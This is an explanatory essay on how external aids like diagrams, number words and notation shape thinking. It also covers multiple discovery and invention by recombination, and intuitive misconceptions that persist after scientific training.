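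Two representations can contain the same information and still differ in how much work they take to use. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call them informationally equivalent if a person could work out everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent only if every conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other.

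Their simplest example has two weights hanging from ropes that run over three pulleys. The problem is to find how much heavier the second weight must be for everything to balance, and solving it takes seven easy steps. If the first weight is 1, its rope pulls with a force of 1 on both sides of its pulley, so the rope holding that pulley pulls with a force of 2. Continuing in this way gives a second weight of 5.

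Larkin and Simon worked through these steps as a computer program might, using a written list of 25 facts such as which rope goes over which pulley. The facts needed for one step were often far apart in the list. The last step also required going through the whole list to check that no other rope supported the second weight. Altogether the program had to look at 138 items. When they organised the same facts by location, as a diagram does, each step needed only facts from the same place or the one next to it, so the program had to do almost no searching.

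Diagrams also make some facts visible that a text leaves unstated. In a geometry problem from Larkin and Simon, two lines cross between a pair of parallel lines, and the reader has to prove that the two resulting triangles are identical. The text doesn't specify where the triangles are, but a reader who draws the four lines sees them at once.

Larkin and Simon counted the steps of an imagined program and did not time any people. The figure of 138 depends on their assumption that a reader goes through a list item by item, whereas a good reader would skip around. But they report that everyone they saw work on the pulley problem used pencil and paper.

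Larkin and Simon also stress that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it. A chess expert sees at a glance that a line of squares is open, while a beginner just sees some empty squares. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon suggest that the students haven't yet learned to make inferences from them. So people have to inherit the skill of using a diagram as well as the diagram itself.

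### Moving things in order to think

People also rearrange objects to save themselves thinking. In the video game Tetris, shapes fall from the top and the player turns and shifts them to fill gaps at the bottom. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found that players make some of these moves to simplify the problem rather than to put the piece where it belongs, and called such moves epistemic actions. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, cite Kirsh and Maglio's estimate that turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds.

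Maglio and Kirsh report in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* that Tetris players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve, as one would expect if they were learning to use the screen to think. Later research on a wider range of players found the opposite, so it is unclear whether experts use the screen this way more than beginners do. These extra moves make the thinking easier but are not essential to it, since players can rotate a shape in their minds if they have to.

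### Number words

The best evidence that an aid can make a thought possible comes from number words. They do a similar job to marks on paper, and people have to learn them from other people.

The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, have three words that earlier researchers translated as "one", "two" and "many". Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, showed Pirahã speakers spools of thread and asked how many there were. When the researchers started with one spool and added more, speakers used the word translated as "one" only for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten and took spools away, speakers used it for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few". As far as the researchers could tell, the language has no way of expressing an exact number.

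Before this naming task, the researchers had asked 14 adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools.

| How the researchers presented the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an even line facing the person | 54 of 56 |
| In a line of uneven groups | 50 of 56 |
| In a line pointing away from the person | 24 of 56 |
| In a line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

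The Pirahã did well when they could put a balloon next to each spool, which they can do without knowing the total. They did much worse when they had to remember how many spools there were. They also did badly when the line of spools pointed away from them, because they could still see the spools but could no longer pair the objects side by side. Frank and colleagues conclude that the Pirahã understand that one more or one fewer makes a match wrong, but have no way to carry an exact quantity from one time or place to another.

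The success with spools in view is uncertain. In 2004 Peter Gordon found mistakes in this task too, though Frank and colleagues suspect that the batteries he used had rolled about. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* compares three studies of the Pirahã, two of which found such mistakes, and concludes that people need language to recognise quantities above three exactly. The studies all found that the Pirahã have trouble when a task requires memory.

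The Pirahã differ from other people in far more than number words, so it is useful to test people who have number words but are prevented from using them. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) gave Americans similar tasks while preventing them from counting, and the Americans performed much like the Pirahã. In *Exact number concepts depend on language*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi compared adults within one society, the Tsimane of Bolivia, some of whom can count much further than others. People matched quantities exactly only within the range they could count, and estimated beyond it. Better counters may have had more schooling, but schooling alone is unlikely to explain why each person stopped matching exactly near the end of their own counting range.

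Someone could also carry an exact number to another place without words, by raising a finger for each spool or, with training, by using an abacus.

### The abacus in the head

An abacus shows each digit of a number as beads in a column. In parts of Asia, children learn to calculate on an abacus and then on an imagined one, a method called mental abacus. They sometimes move their fingers as if pushing beads. *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* reports that children in India seem to hold the image as a set of separate columns. Using language at the same time barely disrupted practised users, but it did disrupt people who calculated in the ordinary way. People can therefore represent exact numbers without words, though both methods depend on a system they were taught.

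Removing an aid can give a misleading result. An expert abacus user can still calculate without the abacus because she has learned to picture it.

*Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez, Sullivan et al., 2016) reports a randomised trial of whether practice of this kind improves memory or reasoning in general. The trial followed 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged five to seven at the start, for three years. Some learned mental abacus while the others spent the same amount of extra time on ordinary mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic abilities improved no more than the other group's. Children who began with better spatial memory gained more from the technique.

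The result fits the mixed view that ability and culture increase each other's effect. The children's arithmetic improved because they had a better method, and how much it improved depended partly on the memory they started with. However, *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2018) found no significant improvement in calculation among American children in their first two years of school.

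### Greek diagrams, calculus and particle physics

The strongest claim for external aids is that whole fields would not exist without them. This is hard to test experimentally, so the evidence comes from history.

Reviel Netz, a historian of mathematics, argues in *The Shaping of Deduction in Greek Mathematics* (1999) that the lettered diagram was central to how the Greeks developed proof. A Greek proof refers to a line AB or a point C, but the text often doesn't specify where the points are, so a reader needs the diagram to follow it. Some steps also depend on the diagram. In the first proof of his *Elements*, Euclid constructs a triangle with equal sides on a line AB. He draws two circles, one centered on A and passing through B, the other centered on B and passing through A. The circles cross at C, which becomes the third corner. Euclid's axioms don't guarantee that the circles cross,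 but a reader can see in the diagram that they do.

In 1899 David Hilbert published axioms from which geometers could prove results without relying on diagrams. Geometry therefore doesn't strictly require diagrams, but Hilbert started from two thousand years of work with them.

In calculus, we can compare two notations for the same ideas. Leibniz wrote the rate at which y changes with x as dy/dx, while Newton put a dot over the y. Suppose y changes twice as fast as u, and u changes three times as fast as x. Then y changes six times as fast as x, and Leibniz's notation makes the rule look obvious:

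dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx

In the chain rule, dy/dx = (dy/du)(du/dx), the du seems to cancel, as it would in ordinary fractions. Mathematicians did not justify calculus rigorously until the nineteenth century, but before then people could apply the rule correctly by following the symbols.

British mathematicians kept Newton's dot notation for calculus through the eighteenth century and fell behind those on the Continent. The notation may have held them back, but so may their isolation after the quarrel over who had invented calculus. In 1812 Charles Babbage and other Cambridge students founded a society to promote Leibniz's notation. Newton had made his discoveries without it, so it can't have been necessary for them, but it made calculus easier for people less able than Newton.

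In 1948 Richard Feynman introduced diagrams that show how particles such as electrons and photons might interact. Each line and junction corresponds to a factor in an equation, so a physicist can draw every possible diagram of a given complexity and turn each into a term to calculate. Julian Schwinger got the same early results from equations alone, and in 1949 Freeman Dyson showed that the two methods were equivalent. For these early results the diagrams only made the work easier, but more precise calculations need many more diagrams. Calculating the electron's magnetism takes one diagram for the first correction, 7 for the second, 72 for the third, 891 for the fourth and 12,672 for the fifth. Even with a computer to do the sums, probably nobody would have kept track of that many terms without some such notation.

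In each of these cases, somebody did part of the work without the aid or later showed that this was possible. History therefore provides stronger evidence that notation makes steps easier than that it makes thoughts possible. But when a calculation has thousands of steps, making each one easier can determine whether anyone finishes it.

### Is the notebook part of the mind?

Clark and Chalmers go further and argue that some external aids are literally part of the mind. Their argument rests on the parity principle, which says that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head.

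Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga, who wants to visit a museum in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the address and sets off too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. He always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what is written in it. The philosopher Brie Gertler regards this claim about beliefs as more contentious than the claim that a device such as a calculator could be part of someone's mental processing.

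In a 2001 paper and a later book, both called *The Bounds of Cognition*, Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that Clark and Chalmers mistake working closely with the mind for being part of it. They also argue that the words in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean, while thoughts have meaning without such agreement. Memory also works differently from a notebook, since people tend to remember the first and last items of a list best, while a notebook holds every item equally well. Clark and Chalmers can answer that these differences don't affect what Otto can do, and the dispute is then about how to define a mind.

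The cultural account of competence doesn't depend on whether external aids are part of the mind or tools that the mind uses. Either way, an accountant inherited written numerals and would do her job badly without them.

### Somebody had to invent it

A defender of the domain-general account can object that somebody had to think well enough to invent each notation. Leibniz, for example, thought hard about symbols, tried out alternatives and discussed them in letters to other mathematicians. Users need ability too. Frank and colleagues point out that other animals can't handle exact numbers as human adults do, even after extensive training.

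This shows that developing notation takes capable people, but not that any of them had to be able to do it without their predecessors' work. Algebraic notation developed in stages. Robert Recorde introduced the equals sign in 1557, François Viète used letters for known as well as unknown quantities in 1591, and René Descartes wrote powers much as we do now in 1637. Each had learned mathematics in the notation of his day and changed part of it. Many improvements in notation also combined existing ideas. A counting board already had a separate line for each power of ten, so anyone who wrote down the number of counters on each line, and marked the empty lines, would have come close to place value.

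Even exceptional ability doesn't guarantee that a person will find a better notation. Greek numerals weren't suited to very large numbers, so Archimedes devised a system for naming them and used it to estimate how many grains of sand would fill the universe. His system could name numbers far larger than the estimate required, but he did not arrive at the place-value numerals that seven-year-olds use today.

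## Multiple discovery and invention by recombination

Archimedes missed place value, but others discovered it more than once. Babylonian and Chinese mathematicians used it, and so did the Maya, who can't have learned it from either. When two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention, historians call it a multiple discovery, or a multiple. Newton and Leibniz's calculus is the usual example.

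Defenders of the cultural argument treat multiples as evidence that a discovery depends more on the knowledge available at the time than on the person who makes it. The strength of this evidence depends on how common multiples are and whether the discoverers really found the same thing.

### Natural selection and the conservation of energy

By 1858 Darwin had worked on natural selection for about twenty years without publishing it. That June he received a manuscript from Wallace, who was collecting animals in what is now Indonesia. Darwin wrote to his friend Charles Lyell, a geologist, that Wallace "could not have made a better short abstract" of a sketch Darwin had written in 1842, which Wallace had never seen. Wallace also used terms that Darwin had chosen as chapter titles.

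Darwin had praised an earlier paper by Wallace, and Wallace knew that Darwin was preparing a large book on species. But Wallace didn't know Darwin's theory, and he later recalled hoping that his own idea would be as new to Darwin as it was to him.

Darwin and Wallace had started from similar material. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that both had travelled among islands and read Robert Chambers's popular book on evolution. Both had also read Thomas Malthus, who argued that human populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Each applied this to animals and plants, and concluded that if more are born than can survive, those with useful variations will leave more offspring.

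The match is much looser for the conservation of energy, the law that energy can change form but its total stays the same. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn named twelve people who had discovered at least part of it, mostly between 1830 and 1850. In Kuhn's account, quoted in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (Kipnis, 2014), only Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz combined a general law with calculations. Four others, including the engineer Sadi Carnot, calculated how much work a given amount of heat could do but didn't extend the idea to other kinds of energy. The rest, among them Michael Faraday, described a single "force" that takes many forms and never disappears.

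Even the four who had a general law didn't all mean the same thing by it. Colding, a Danish engineer, believed that the forces of nature expressed God's essence and so could not perish. Kragh explains in *Conservation and controversy* (2009) that Colding counted thinking among these forces and concluded that the others, such as heat and motion, must decline as intellectual life grows. No physicist today would accept that conclusion. Kragh adds that we can see only in hindsight that even Mayer and Joule had discovered the same thing.

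The discoverers were also less isolated than Kuhn suggested. *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, expands the list to twenty people and finds that nearly all of them had met some of the others or knew of their work. This still leaves open why so many people were working on related ideas. Kuhn's three suggestions, as listed by Bowler and Morus (2020), are all cultural: interest in engines, new ways of converting one kind of power into another, and a philosophy that looked for unity in nature.

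### Are inventions inevitable?

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 cases in which people independently made the same discovery or invention at about the same time. They concluded that once the preconditions for an invention exist, somebody will make it.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, hypothesizing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He noted that Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist, had left many discoveries unpublished and that other people made them again. On this view, a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception, and it may have only one because everyone else heard about it and stopped looking. Merton (1963) also observed that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly noticed multiples, apparently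 independently.

The argument from multiples to culture runs as follows.

1. Several people make the same discovery soon after its ingredients become available.
2. Those people differ in character and circumstances but share the ingredients.
3. The ingredients therefore explain the discovery better than any one person does.

Recombination explains the timing of discoveries well, since nobody could have applied Malthus to animals before Malthus wrote. But thousands of people read him, and very few thought of natural selection. Wallace asked in 1908 why he and Darwin had succeeded where so many greater intellects had failed. He began his answer by noting that both had been keen beetle collectors in their youth, and he credited neither with superior intelligence.

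Wallace may have been too modest. A list of multiple discoveries includes only people who succeeded, so we can't tell from it whether ability mattered. To find out, we would have to compare the discoverers with people who had the same knowledge and experience but missed the idea. Newton and Leibniz knew much of the same seventeenth-century mathematics, but they were also two of the most able people in Europe.

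Merton thought genius was compatible with multiple discovery. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiples, which involved a total of 30 other scientists, and he argued that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists. If so, losing Kelvin would have delayed a lot of physics, but other people would have done most of it eventually.

### What chance alone would produce

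The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that many multiples could arise by chance, even if no discovery is inevitable. If there are 1,000 possible discoveries and enough successful attempts to average one each, luck will spread the successes unevenly, so some discoveries will be made two or three times and others never.

The Poisson distribution describes this kind of unevenness. If the average number of successes is m, the share of discoveries that get exactly k successes is:

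mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! defined as 1. When m is 1, the share with no successes is 1 ÷ 2.718, or about 37%. The table shows how the result changes with m.

| Average successes (m) | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | More than one does | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
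| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If each possible discovery is made once on average, multiples make up 42% of the discoveries people make, but people still miss more than a third of the possible ones. Because nobody can list the missed discoveries, a historian looking at the multiples might easily think that discoveries were inevitable.

Merton's data fit this average fairly well. He and Elinor Barber collected 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 three and 17 four. For 1,000 possible discoveries, the model predicts 184, 61 and 15. If the average were 3, which would make most discoveries nearly certain, there would be as many triples as pairs. But publication also makes large multiples rarer, because people rarely set out to discover what they have already read about, so the true average could be higher than the one that fits the data.

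The model can't show whether culture or ability matters more. Education and access to books affect how many people are in a position to try, while ability affects each person's chance of success. But a thousand people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance will produce one success on average, as will ten people who each have a 1 in 10 chance, and the proportion of multiples will be almost the same in both cases.

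### How often scientists are beaten to a result

Ogburn and Thomas's list can't show how common multiples are, because it doesn't count the discoveries that only one person made. It also favours famous cases. The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2012 that nearly every major invention came from two or more teams working independently, but his evidence also comes from inventions that became important.

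The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, brings together studies that cover ordinary work as well.

| Evidence | What counts as a multiple | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | Someone else got there first on a project | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams worked on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| New technical words in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduced the word in the same year | 5.6% |
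| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office ruled on rival claims to one invention | 0.02% |

Each figure has problems. In the survey, 1.2% of academics said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, and Clancy doubles this because the average project was presumably half finished. The figure for new words is probably too high, since one author may have written several of the papers. The protein study is the most reliable because researchers in that field normally deposit their results in a confidential database before they publish, so the records show when two teams were working on the same problem.

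In Simonton's model, if 2.5% of discoveries are made more than once, each possible discovery is made an average of only 0.05 times, and people miss 95% of them. That is too pessimistic, because these studies mostly count people who had the same idea at nearly the same time, and someone else might have had it ten years later. Clancy therefore asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea and other people had a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year. After twenty years, there would still be a 54–67% chance that nobody had published it.

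Important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the chance of someone else publishing an important idea is 10% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 12%. Famous cases of multiple discovery are therefore compatible with a low overall rate. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of going undiscovered are those whose importance nobody can see in advance, because few people are working on them.

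Wars give some idea of what happens when groups of scientists can't read each other's work. During the First World War, scientists on opposing sides largely lost access to each other's journals, and the topics of their papers grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years, despite asking everyone in the country who might be able to help. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

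American and Soviet mathematics diverged while the two communities were separated, which suggests that shared ingredients don't make discoveries inevitable. One reason for the divergence was Andrei Kolmogorov, who did important work on probability in the 1930s and then attracted outstanding students to Moscow for decades. His influence came partly from his own ability and partly from the school he built, so his case can support both individual and cultural explanations of discovery.

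### New ideas from old ones

Muthukrishna and Henrich think that multiples, or independent inventions of the same thing, occur because inventors recombine existing ideas. People who know the same ideas are likely to combine them in the same way. An incandescent light bulb, for instance, combines electricity, a filament, a glass bulb and an inert gas or vacuum. At least 22 people had made one before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan improved it and sold it successfully.

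The economist Martin Weitzman modeled this process in 1998. He compared ideas to plant varieties, which breeders cross to produce new varieties that they can cross again. Suppose a society starts with four ideas, tries every pair, and finds that a third of the pairs produce a useful new idea. In the next round, it tries every pair that includes a new idea.

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to try | Useful new ideas |
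|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 21 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 | 826 | about 275 |

Growth is slow at first and then explosive, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of ideas. Soon there are more pairs than anyone can test. If the society can try only 100 pairs per round, it gains about 33 ideas in round five instead of 275, and about 33 in every later round. Weitzman concluded that people's capacity to develop promising ideas limits long-run growth, since there will always be plenty of combinations. Progress then depends on how much work people do and how well they choose what to work on.

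W. Brian Arthur, an economist, and Wolfgang Polak wrote that "New technologies are never created from nothing", because inventors make them from existing components, and each new technology can then become a component of others. They illustrated this with a computer program that joined simple logic circuits at random and kept the useful ones. The program eventually built circuits that could add numbers, but this depended on simpler circuits having been useful along the way.

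Inventors combine what things can do, so someone has to understand at least roughly what that is. Arthur did not mean that they literally bolt old devices together, a point Derex takes up in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*. Someone familiar with spears and bow drills, which use a string to spin a stick, might have been well placed to invent the hunting bow. But a hunting bow isn't a bow drill attached to a spear. Its inventor had to notice that a bent stick stores energy and that the energy could launch a projectile.

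### Patents and papers

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, measured recombination in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new, choosing from about 161,000 codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. Over the whole period, 77% of patents had at least two codes.

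Few new technology codes have appeared since about 1870, but the number of new combinations of codes has grown as fast as the number of patents. About 60% of patents introduce a new combination, and the rest reuse an existing one. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now rely almost entirely on combining existing technologies.

The codes probably exaggerate this. Inventors had already used about 150,000 of them by the late nineteenth century, leaving only about 11,000 for the period that produced the transistor and genetic engineering. A classification like that must describe many new principles as combinations of old ones. A new combination may also be a very small step. Kim, Cerigo and colleagues stress in *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact* that some combinations are much more novel than others. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, a breakthrough that let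 biologists join genes from different organisms, had 20 of its 24 codes in the same broad class.

Scientific papers provide similar evidence. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and his colleagues looked at which journals appeared together in the references of 17.9 million papers, and compared how often each pairing occurred with how often it would occur by chance. Papers that cited mostly familiar pairings along with a few unusual ones were the most successful. About 9% of them were among the most cited 5% of papers, nearly twice the average rate. Teams were 37.7% more likely than lone authors to add unusual pairings to familiar ones.

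Citations measure attention as well as quality, and strong researchers may read more widely. Still, the results suggest that unusual ideas succeed most when combined with a lot of conventional knowledge, which authors have to learn from other people.

### What recombination leaves out

The 161,000 patent codes allow about 13 billion pairs, most of which would be useless. Inventors reuse old combinations far more often than they would if they searched at random, so something must guide them. It could be training, imitation of recent successes, or insight into what might work, but the patent data don't show which.

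Planning ahead may help too. In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017) used data from language, cooking and technology to study how the number of possible designs grows as people acquire components. They found that a component of little use at first may later become more valuable than its rivals, which looks like luck to someone who didn't foresee it. An inventor who can predict this has an advantage over one who always picks whatever is most useful now.

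Some inventions result from accidents rather than the inventor's choice. Charles Goodyear discovered how to make rubber durable when some of it touched a hot stove. Muthukrishna and Henrich list many such cases, including penicillin and the microwave oven, as evidence against the idea of the heroic inventor. They also note that Goodyear already knew about the rubber industry's problems, so he could see why the accident mattered. He got that knowledge from other people, but he had to notice for himself that it was relevant.

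New concepts are harder to explain as combinations. Nobody in 1840 could combine the concept of energy with anything, because physicists still used the word "force" for several different quantities. Other advances come from giving up an assumption. Einstein assessed patents on synchronising clocks, and Muthukrishna and Henrich suggest that this work fed into his thought experiments about time. But the mathematician Henri Poincaré had also written about synchronising clocks with light signals, and he knew the relevant physics at least as well. Einstein gave up the idea of a true time belonging to the ether, the medium supposed to carry light, while Poincaré kept it. If that step counts as recombination because it combined old physics with a doubt about time, then almost any thought would count.

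Recombination also doesn't explain why discoveries now take more research effort. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that continuing to double the density of computer chips at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar trends in farming and medicine. If new combinations were all that mattered, a growing stock of ideas should have made progress easier. People may have already found the easiest useful combinations, or each generation may have to spend longer learning existing knowledge before it can contribute, which would delay the discoveries that knowledge makes possible.

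## Intuitive misconceptions that survive scientific training

Some of what science students learn contradicts what they already believe. According to the fourth premise of the cultural argument, they learn the science without losing the earlier beliefs, so training adds skills to a mind but leaves the rest of it mostly unchanged.

An intuitive theory is a set of untaught expectations about how objects, living things or minds behave. A misconception is any belief that science contradicts. Some misconceptions come from intuitive theories. For example, Zaitchik (2014) argues that young children identify life with animals, which they think of as agents that make things happen. These children therefore think the sun and wind are alive and plants aren't. People learn other misconceptions from each other, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

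### A ball leaving a curved tube

In 1980 Michael McCloskey and his colleagues showed 47 students drawings of curved tubes, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it came out. Once the ball has left the tube, nothing pushes it sideways, so it travels in a straight line. For a tube shaped like a C, 33% of the students drew a curve, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*. Most of the students had studied physics. Twenty-two had taken one high school course, and 10 had studied it at college.

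McCloskey thought these students believed that the tube gives the ball a curving push, which keeps it moving in a curve until the push runs out. This belief is close to the medieval theory of impetus, which Pinker lists among people's untaught beliefs about the world.

Children don't seem to start out with this belief. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, found that preschoolers did as well on the problem as college students, while schoolchildren did worse. Answers also depend on how the problem is presented. People do better when it involves something familiar, such as water leaving a curved hose, when they can watch the ball move (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985, *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*), or when they have to catch a real ball (*The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*). The same person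 may draw a curved path on paper and still put a hand in the right place to catch the ball.

Physicists make a related mistake when they have no time to reason. In 2001 Maria Kozhevnikov and Mary Hegarty showed people moving objects that suddenly vanished and tested their memory of where each one had been. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* explains that people typically remember the object as further along than it was, on a path that fits impetus better than Newton's laws. Kozhevnikov and Hegarty found this even among physics experts, who knew the correct laws. But the error may come from perception rather than belief, just as people who know that two lines are the same length can still see one as longer.

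### Timed questions for students and professors

Psychologists look for beliefs that people have supposedly given up by asking them to judge statements as quickly as they can. For *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) wrote 200 statements about ten fields, in matched sets.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Science and intuition agree | Fish are alive | Rocks are alive |
| Science and intuition conflict | Coral is alive | The sun is alive |

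In all ten fields, the 65 students were less accurate, and usually slower, on statements that conflicted with childhood theories than on statements that agreed with them. If learning biology had erased the childhood theory, they should have answered both kinds equally well. A larger 2012 study of 150 students by Shtulman and Valcarcel, covered by Scientific American, found signs of conflict for 86% of its 50 concepts.

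Some of these students had probably never mastered the science. In the 2011 study, they got only 50% of the conflicting statements about mechanics right and 47% of those about evolution, about what they would have scored by guessing. The results in these two fields are therefore poor evidence that misconceptions survive scientific training. The statements about living bodies are better evidence, because the students got 71% of the conflicting ones right.

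Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the same statements to 48 older adults, 21 of them professors. The table shows how much worse each group did when science and intuition conflicted.

| | Drop in accuracy | Extra time per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 27 people who weren't professors | 20 points | 0.72 seconds |
| 11 humanities professors | 13 points | 0.82 seconds |
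| 10 science professors | 9 points | 0.46 seconds |

Shtulman and Harrington conclude that scientists are no more immune to the conflict than anyone else, because the differences in delay between groups weren't statistically significant. But the scientists' delay was little more than half that of the humanities professors, and with only ten scientists the study could easily have missed a real reduction. Shtulman and Young (2024) also point out in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that most of the questions were outside each scientist's own field.

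Asking biologists what is alive is a fairer test. *Does Adult Category Verification Reflect Child-like Concepts?* (Goldberg, 2001) found that students took over 50 milliseconds longer to agree that plants are living things than that animals are, and made almost 10% more mistakes, even though the words were matched for length and how common they are. *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge* (Goldberg and Thompson-Schill, 2009) then tested biology professors. According to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, they worked at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had taught for 25 years on average. The professors had less trouble with plants than students did, but still more than they had with animals. With non-living things, such as rivers, they did no better than the students. Even this experiment may not have tested people on what they work with every day, since a professor who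 studies chemical reactions inside cells may seldom need to think about whether an elm is alive.

Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013) asked 80 physical scientists to judge explanations of natural events. Some explanations wrongly gave nature a purpose, such as the claim that moss forms around rocks in order to stop soil erosion. The scientists accepted more of these when they had to answer quickly, but they remained accurate on other questions, so they weren't simply being careless. They accepted fewer of the faulty explanations than students did, but about as many as humanities scholars. Long education seems to weaken the habit of seeing purposes in nature, but scientific training doesn't seem to weaken it further.

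### Brain scans and Alzheimer's disease

Many researchers think people answer slowly because they are suppressing the intuitive answer. Slow answers alone don't show this, so some researchers have looked for signs of it in the brain. In 2014 Steve Masson and his colleagues scanned physics experts and novices while they looked at electric circuits, some of which looked plausible but couldn't work. When the experts judged these circuits, they had more activity than the novices in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area linked with noticing errors and conflicts. In an earlier study, Kevin Dunbar and his colleagues found greater activity in the same area in students who watched films of falling balls, even though they correctly judged that large and small balls fall at the same rate.

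The scans are compatible with suppression but don't demonstrate it, because the anterior cingulate cortex is active in many kinds of difficult or surprising tasks. Noticing that a circuit is impossible could raise activity in this region even if an expert is no longer tempted to believe the circuit would work. Novices who think the circuit is fine wouldn't show this increase because they don't notice an error.

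People with Alzheimer's disease provide more direct evidence. When Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon asked patients what it means to be alive, the patients mentioned movement more often than eating, breathing or growing. Unlike healthy people of the same age, they tended to say, as young children do, that the sun and the wind are alive and that trees and flowers aren't. The patients had presumably known better for most of their lives, so the childlike answers reappeared when they could no longer use the biology they had learned.

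Shtulman and Young attribute this to a loss of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response. However, Shtulman and Harrington note that the patients performed normally on tasks about physical objects that made the same mental demands. A general loss of inhibitory control should have impaired their performance on those tasks too. The patients may instead have lost some of their knowledge of biology. They may also have worked out an answer on the spot, remembering that animals move, rather than recovering a theory they had held at the age of five.

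### Three explanations of the delay

Shtulman and his colleagues think that the intuitive theory survives and competes with the scientific one. Shtulman and Young tried to reduce this competition with a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter. Accuracy on conflicting statements about the topic rose from 81% to 92%. People also became faster, but no more so on the topic they had studied than on the other. In a separate experiment, students who saw scientific diagrams between statements also became more accurate but no faster. Shtulman and Young conclude that learning science is "a process of accretion rather than refinement", in which people add a new way of thinking and must then learn when to prefer it. But seven minutes is very little practice, and the biology professors' smaller delay suggests that decades of it do more.

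The education researcher Andrea diSessa thinks most people never had a theory of physics. In his view, untrained knowledge consists of many small, loosely connected ideas, such as that motion dies away or that more effort produces more result, and the situation determines which one comes to mind. Kim (1999) describes the disagreement between researchers who think students reason like impetus theorists and those who think their knowledge is piecemeal. The curved tube results support diSessa's view, because someone with a real theory of impetus should expect water from a hose to curve as well.

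Shtulman and Harrington reply that the delays appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every field, and that scientists had them too, even though scientists' beliefs are hardly fragmented. Neither point is decisive, because many separate fragments could produce delays across a whole field, and a scientist could have a well-organised theory and still keep some old fragments.

The delays may also have nothing to do with childhood beliefs. People are slower to agree that an olive is a fruit than that an apple is, because olives are unusual fruits and not because people are suppressing an earlier theory of fruit. They may be slow to classify coral as alive for the same reason, since it is an unusual living thing.

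Ambiguous words could cause delays too. In everyday speech "weight" means heaviness, so anyone asked whether air has weight must decide which sense applies. Some of the statements are also debatable. Shtulman and Valcarcel count "fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame consists largely of hot gas and glowing soot, so a chemist would have good reason to hesitate. The statements about fractions contain no ambiguous words, yet students were still about 0.6 seconds slower on the conflicting ones, such as the true statement that 1/13 is greater than 1/30. But that delay could come from a habit of treating larger numerals as larger quantities, which is much simpler than a theory.

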